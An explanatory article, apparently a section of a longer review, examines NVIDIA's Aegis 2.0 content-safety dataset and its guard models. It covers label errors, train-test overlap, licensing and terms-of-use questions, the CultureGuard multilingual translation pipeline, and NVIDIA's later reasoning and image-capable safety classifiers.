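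By late 2026, much smaller models had outscored NemoGuard on Aegis 2.0 prompts. Lenin and colleagues list an F1 of 0.879 for their guard model with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.892 for a version with 4 billion, compared with 0.868 for NemoGuard. NemoGuard still has the highest score in their comparison on Aegis 2.0 replies, at 0.876, but it averages 0.781 across six sets of replies, compared with 0.836 for their newer 0.8-billion-parameter model.

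That newer model wrongly flagged 27% of the safe replies in Aegis 2.0, its highest false-alarm rate on any of the six sets. Extra training aimed at false alarms barely changed the figure. This may be partly because ambiguous content, which annotators marked Needs Caution, seems to be labeled safe in the released data, so flagging it counts as a false alarm. About 51% of the prompts in the main released training file are labeled unsafe, which fits the share that annotators clearly marked unsafe. Counting Needs Caution as unsafe would have raised it to about 65%.

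Wrong labels are another possible reason. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an earlier version of their model made on the six sets, and blamed 19.4% on mistaken labels and 18.1% on differences in policy. They judged the errors by their own policy and gave no separate figures for Aegis 2.0, so this is only weak evidence about its quality.

### An audit of the released files

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, checked the Aegis 2.0 files before using them to train small classifiers. They found 33,416 rows, 832 fewer than the Aegis 2.0 paper describes. In 990 of the rows, the prompt is replaced by the word "REDACTED" and a pointer to data that NVIDIA does not distribute.

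They also found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows, or 11%, have a prompt that also appears in the training data. A model trained on Aegis 2.0 has already seen those prompts, which may inflate its test score. For 34 of the 219, the two copies have different labels, so a model that memorized the training label would get those rows wrong. Within the training data, 165 prompts appear with both labels. The labelling rule could produce such conflicts, because a prompt's label can depend on whether the reply is harmful. Alderete and colleagues reported the overlap on NVIDIA's dataset page in September 2026, and it was still unresolved when they published in October.

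The audit also shows that only 4,682 of the 30,007 training rows have a human label for the reply, though many of the other rows have no reply to label.

The synthetic refusals cause a different problem for anyone who trains a model on prompts alone. Their file repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts from the main training file, some more than once, and raises the unsafe share of the usable training prompts from 50.7% to 59.1%. Alderete and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models on this data and compared them with a general 8-billion-parameter model that they had only instructed to classify prompts. The small models did better on the Aegis 2.0 test set, but they flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while the larger model flagged 2–3%. The researchers think the extra unsafe prompts may have contributed. They did not test NemoGuard, which is twenty times larger and was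 also trained on replies, so its false-alarm rate on such prompts could be quite different.

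## Commercial use, release and the later multilingual models

Anyone can download Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat, BeaverTails and WildGuard's training data. Ghosh and colleagues argue that Aegis 2.0 differs from the other three because a company can train a product on it without breaking the terms of use of another company's model.

### Terms on a model's output

A public dataset's compilers choose a licence for their own work, but if they used a commercial chatbot to write or label the examples, they also agreed to the chatbot's terms of use. A permissive licence on the dataset doesn't cancel those terms.

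OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), for example, barred customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Customers could train classifiers on output, but could not distribute them or offer them commercially to third parties. A guard model is a classifier, so a company could probably have trained one on GPT-4's output for its own use. NVIDIA publishes its guard models, so it could not have relied on the classifier exception, and the models arguably compete with OpenAI's moderation service. In a later agreement, OpenAI kept the ban on competing models, subject to a "Permitted Exception".

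Ghosh and colleagues trace each rival dataset back to OpenAI's models:

- ToxicChat has replies from Vicuna, a chatbot whose developers trained it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online.
- BeaverTails has replies from Alpaca, whose developers trained it on text from OpenAI models.
- WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, has a training set that is 85% GPT-4 output.

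BeaverTails is the closest of these to Aegis 2.0 because it also has human labels and a taxonomy, with 14 categories. The other two only mark examples as harmful or not. BeaverTails and ToxicChat are also less directly linked to OpenAI than WildGuardMix is, since another model wrote their replies. Ghosh and colleagues still classify all three as unsuitable for commercial training.

Courts may not enforce such terms. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright mostly doesn't cover model outputs, so the owner may have nothing to license. They think bans on competing models are probably even weaker than bans on harmful uses. When they wrote, some platforms had suspended accounts, but no model maker had sought damages or an injunction.

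A company that only downloads a dataset may also never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. It still has reasons to be careful, since a supplier can close its account and its own customers may ask where the training data came from. The case for Aegis 2.0 is therefore that it lowers a legal risk, but Ghosh and colleagues have not shown that using the other datasets would be unlawful.

### Testing the claim to be first

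Ghosh and colleagues call Aegis 2.0 the first training dataset for content moderation "fully suitable for commercial use". A legal department verified that the four collections of prompts had commercial-friendly licences. The team also considers the models that generated the replies and refusals safe for commercial use. No OpenAI model generated or labelled the replies.

The word "first" is hard to justify. The paper compares Aegis 2.0 with six other datasets, only three of which have training data, but leaves out Aegis 1.0. Aegis 1.0 also combined Anthropic's public prompts, Mistral replies and human labels, so it may have met the same standard a year earlier.

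The legal review also has limits, because people can license only the rights they hold, and one of the four collections consists of jailbreaks that other people had shared online. It is also not certain which prompts the released data contains. The paper lists Do-Not-Answer as a source, but NVIDIA lists only the other three on the card for the released guard model.

The team could not use WildGuard's labels, but it used WildGuard's judgments to guide its choice of LLM jury. WildGuard was trained mostly on GPT-4's output, so GPT-4 indirectly influenced the Aegis labels.

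That influence was small. The team had eight prompt templates and four candidate models, which can form 15 groups, counting single models. If every model in a group used the same template, there were 120 options. Picking one takes less than seven bits of information, whereas copying WildGuard's labels would have taken one bit for each of thousands of replies. Aegis 2.0 is suitable for commercial use in the sense that its files contain no WildGuard labels. But a restricted model helped shape it, and Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether the lawyers considered that step.

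The restriction had only a modest cost in accuracy, since WildGuard's own labels improved the guard model's average F1 by less than 0.02.

### What NVIDIA released

NVIDIA released the paper's Llama3.1-AegisGuard as NemoGuard and now calls it Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2. It also renamed the Aegis AI Content Safety Dataset 2.0 the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2. The table shows the guard model and its successors.

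| Guard model | Release | Base model | Main licence for the model | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | By March 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA Open Model License | Meta's Llama 3.1 licence |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | August 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA Open Model License | Meta's Llama 3.1 licence |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | November 2025 | Gemma 3 4B | NVIDIA Open Model License | Google's Gemma terms |
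| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | March 2026 | Gemma 3 4B | NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License | Google's Gemma terms |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | Gemma 3 4B | OpenMDW-1.1 | Google's Gemma terms |

NVIDIA's documentation page *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety NIM* calls the dataset's licence "commercially friendly" without naming it. The guard model has more conditions. The download is a LoRA adapter that works only with Llama 3.1, so Meta's licence applies alongside NVIDIA's. NVIDIA also offers the model as a hosted service and in a software container, each with further terms. A company that objects to Meta's licence can use the dataset to train a different base model. NVIDIA did this when it moved to Gemma, which is subject to Google's terms of use and list of prohibited uses instead of Meta's terms.

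NVIDIA doesn't list Google's terms for the V2 model, although Gemma generated the refusals in its training data and was one of the jury models. NVIDIA apparently thinks Google's terms cover models built on Gemma's weights but not a model trained partly on Gemma's output.

The card for the V2 model also helps explain why 832 rows are missing from the released data. It lists 25,007 training examples, 1,245 for validation and 1,964 for testing, plus about 5,000 refusals for training and 200 for validation. These add up to 33,416, the number of rows that Alderete and colleagues counted in their audit. All 5,200 refusals are therefore present, and the missing rows come from the part with human labels. Twenty of them are from the test set, which had 1,984 examples in the paper.

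Varshney helped with the release as well as the research. The V2 model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists Varshney as the "dataset card" author and Varshney and Ghosh as contacts.

NVIDIA supports the V2 model in NeMo Guardrails, its open library for adding checks to a chatbot. The library passes messages to the guard model and acts on the result, so a false alarm blocks a user's message. NeMo Curator uses the older Aegis 1.0 classifier to screen text before developers train a model on it. A false alarm there removes a document from the training data without the knowledge of the finished chatbot's users.

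The older classifier still seems popular. Mixpeek's third-party listing, *Aegis AI Content Safety LlamaGuard Defensive 1.0*, shows about 11,000 downloads a month and Meta's Llama 2 licence. Hugging Face showed 1,563 monthly downloads for the V2 model. The two counts may come from different months, and the Hugging Face count leaves out people who use NVIDIA's hosted version.

### CultureGuard

Aegis 2.0 is mainly in English, and chatbots tend to be less safe in other languages. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) measured how often open models replied safely to harmful prompts. One of NVIDIA's small models replied safely 97% of the time in English but only 67% of the time in eight other languages. For Google's Gemma-2-27B, the figures were 97% and 96%.

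Hiring annotators in every region would be expensive, so the CultureGuard team converted Aegis 2.0 into other languages automatically. All eleven authors, including Ghosh, work at NVIDIA. Varshney is not an author and is not mentioned in the acknowledgements. Varshney's connection to the project is through the Aegis 2.0 data and guard model, which CultureGuard reuses.

The pipeline has four stages:

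1. A language model separates culture-bound examples from generic ones. A question about how to rob a house is generic, while a request for a joke about Jews is culture-bound because its relevance varies from country to country.
2. Mixtral-8x22B rewrites the culture-bound examples for each target culture, changing details such as names, places, food and festivals but keeping the intent. For India, the joke about Jews might become one about Sikhs. The text is still in English, because open models write better in English than in most other languages.
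3. Google Translate converts the text into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish or Thai.
4. Software translates the result back into English, and the Aegis 2.0 guard model labels both English versions. The team keeps the example only if the two labels match.

If translation turns a question about making a bomb into one about making a bath bomb, the label changes from unsafe to safe, and Joshi and colleagues discard the example. If a threat becomes an insult, both versions are unsafe and the example can stay. The team accepts this shift because they consider a changed label more damaging than a small change in meaning. They also use a language model to rate each translation, with a low threshold so that they lose few examples.

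The team picked Mixtral partly because it had no licence restrictions and partly because it would rewrite harmful text without refusing. Google Translate also didn't refuse harmful text.

The team then added 10,000 synthetic jailbreak examples and translated those too. The finished dataset has 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English. The team used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA.

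### How much cultural adaptation adds

Joshi and colleagues tested their models on eight sets of prompts or replies. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, averaged across languages. PolyGuard is a rival guard model for 17 languages, unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark by Kang and colleagues.

| Model | Average of eight tests | PolyGuard prompts | XSafety prompts | RTP-LX prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
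| Aegis 2.0 guard model | 64.22 | 57.62 | 35.31 | 66.45 |
| With translated data | 81.69 | 74.85 | 59.88 | 90.39 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.78 | 78.88 | 62.90 | 89.87 |
| With jailbreak data | 83.12 | 79.35 | 62.77 | 89.97 |
| With quality filtering (final) | 84.17 | 79.25 | 66.97 | 91.49 |
| PolyGuard | 83.10 | 84.68 | 64.50 | 86.98 |

Translation accounts for 17.5 of the 20 points gained, and cultural adaptation for only 1.1. Most of that 1.1 comes from the PolyGuard and XSafety prompts. On RTP-LX, a benchmark designed to measure culturally specific toxic content, adaptation lowered the score slightly. The main results don't show how much scores vary between training runs, so a one-point difference could partly be chance.

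The adaptation was often shallow. GPT-4o rated its quality at 3.74 out of 5 on average, and Joshi and colleagues found that Mixtral sometimes altered only surface details or returned the text unchanged.

More seriously, the pipeline removes the examples in which culture matters most. After Mixtral rewrites an example, a jury of four models labels it again, and the team keeps it only if the new label matches the original. This protects against bad rewrites, but it would also discard a remark that is harmless in the United States and a serious insult in India, because its label ought to change. Since all the original annotators lived in the United States, the remaining examples largely reflect American judgments, with local names and settings.

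The taxonomy is also unchanged from Aegis 2.0. It has no category for insulting the monarchy, for example, which is a crime in Thailand. Many operators would not want to block such speech, but any that need to would have to write their own rule. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed taxonomy may miss harms specific to a culture.

The final CultureGuard model beats PolyGuard by only 1.07 points on average. Each model does better on the two tests from its own project. On the other four, CultureGuard averages 87.7 and PolyGuard 85.2. This is stronger evidence for CultureGuard, but at least two of those four, MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming, are collections of harmful prompts, so a model can score higher on them by flagging more, with little penalty for false alarms.

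Joshi and colleagues stress that PolyGuard's training data is three times larger than theirs and relies on labels from GPT-4o, which they say could cause problems for commercial use. Yet PolyGuard is one of the four models on their jury, which voted on which adapted examples to keep and how to label the jailbreak data. The Aegis 2.0 team used WildGuard only to choose a jury, whereas PolyGuard's votes directly affected the contents of this dataset. If GPT-4o's labels make PolyGuard's data unsuitable for commercial use, it is hard to see why votes from a model trained on them raise no concern. The paper doesn't explain this, though the team may have a good legal answer.

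They also call their model the only multilingual guard model with a commercially friendly licence. That claim depends on a strict definition of "multilingual", because the same paper says Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian have some support for other languages. Granite Guardian 3.1 averaged 78.66 on the eight tests, far above the English Aegis model.

The evidence that CultureGuard works in languages outside its training data is stronger. In a separate experiment, a model trained on nine languages averaged 84.95 on prompts in 17 languages. The final model scored 85.15 on the nine training languages. If the two models are equally good on those nine, the average for the other eight is only slightly lower, at about 84.7. Those eight are Korean, Hebrew and six European languages, so the result is little evidence of how well CultureGuard works in languages with much less text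 online.

NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) lists release dates of 1 August 2025 on Hugging Face and 28 October on NVIDIA's site. Its scores match those in the paper, and NVIDIA also supports this model in NeMo Guardrails.

### Images, custom policies and written reasoning

NVIDIA's next guard model, *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B*, is not limited to fixed rules and lets an operator supply a safety policy in ordinary language, such as a ban on financial advice. It can also write a short explanation before its verdict. NVIDIA trained it on Aegis 2.0 and topic-following examples, combined with explanations from larger open models. NVIDIA shortened these explanations to one sentence each so that the guard model would run faster.

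One of those larger models was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released its weights for anyone to download, so commercial use depends mainly on the model's licence rather than on the terms of OpenAI's hosted services, which were an obstacle with GPT-4.

The reasoning model has half as many parameters as the Aegis 2.0 guard model and performs about as well on the Aegis 2.0 test set. Without written reasoning, it has an F1 of 0.869 on prompts and 0.863 on replies. Reasoning raised its average on custom policies from 0.857 to 0.868 but lowered its average on standard safety tests from 0.848 to 0.842. Sreedhar, Traian Rebedea and Parisien, who all co-wrote Aegis 2.0, wrote the research paper that NVIDIA cites for this model. Varshney was not a co-author.

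In March 2026 NVIDIA added image input with its *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, which takes a prompt, an optional image and an optional reply in the same nine languages as CultureGuard. A picture can turn a harmless sentence into a harmful request, as when someone asks how to steal money "from here" and attaches a photo of a bank. A text-only filter can't identify the place.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) combines images with custom policies and written reasoning, and adds Dutch, Italian and Korean. Both 2026 models use the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy by default, and both were trained partly on the CultureGuard dataset. Labels from the original Aegis annotators therefore still influence NVIDIA's newer guard models.

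In the earlier data, an innocent prompt counted as unsafe if it drew a harmful reply. NVIDIA's human-labelled data had few examples of a safe prompt leading to an unsafe reply, so NVIDIA generated more for the 2026 models.

On the Aegis 2.0 test set, Nemotron 3.5 has an F1 of 0.86 on prompts and 0.85 on replies, so the added features reduced its accuracy on text only slightly. Its results on images are mixed. On MM-SafetyBench, a test of harmful requests that include pictures, it has an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.71. These scores are consistent with a test in which every input is harmful, in which case the model would have missed about 45% of them. It wrongly flagged 6% of the inputs in a set of questions about ordinary documents, and 3% or fewer in two other harmless sets.

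Custom policies let an operator loosen the default rules as well as tighten them. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks about supplements for lowering cholesterol. The model labels the question unsafe under the default policy, but safe under a custom policy that allows general health advice.

Written reasoning slows the model and made almost no difference to accuracy on average across the nine custom policies that NVIDIA tested. It raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 for a game developer's policy but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 for a film producer's. An operator would need to test its own policy with and without reasoning before choosing a mode.
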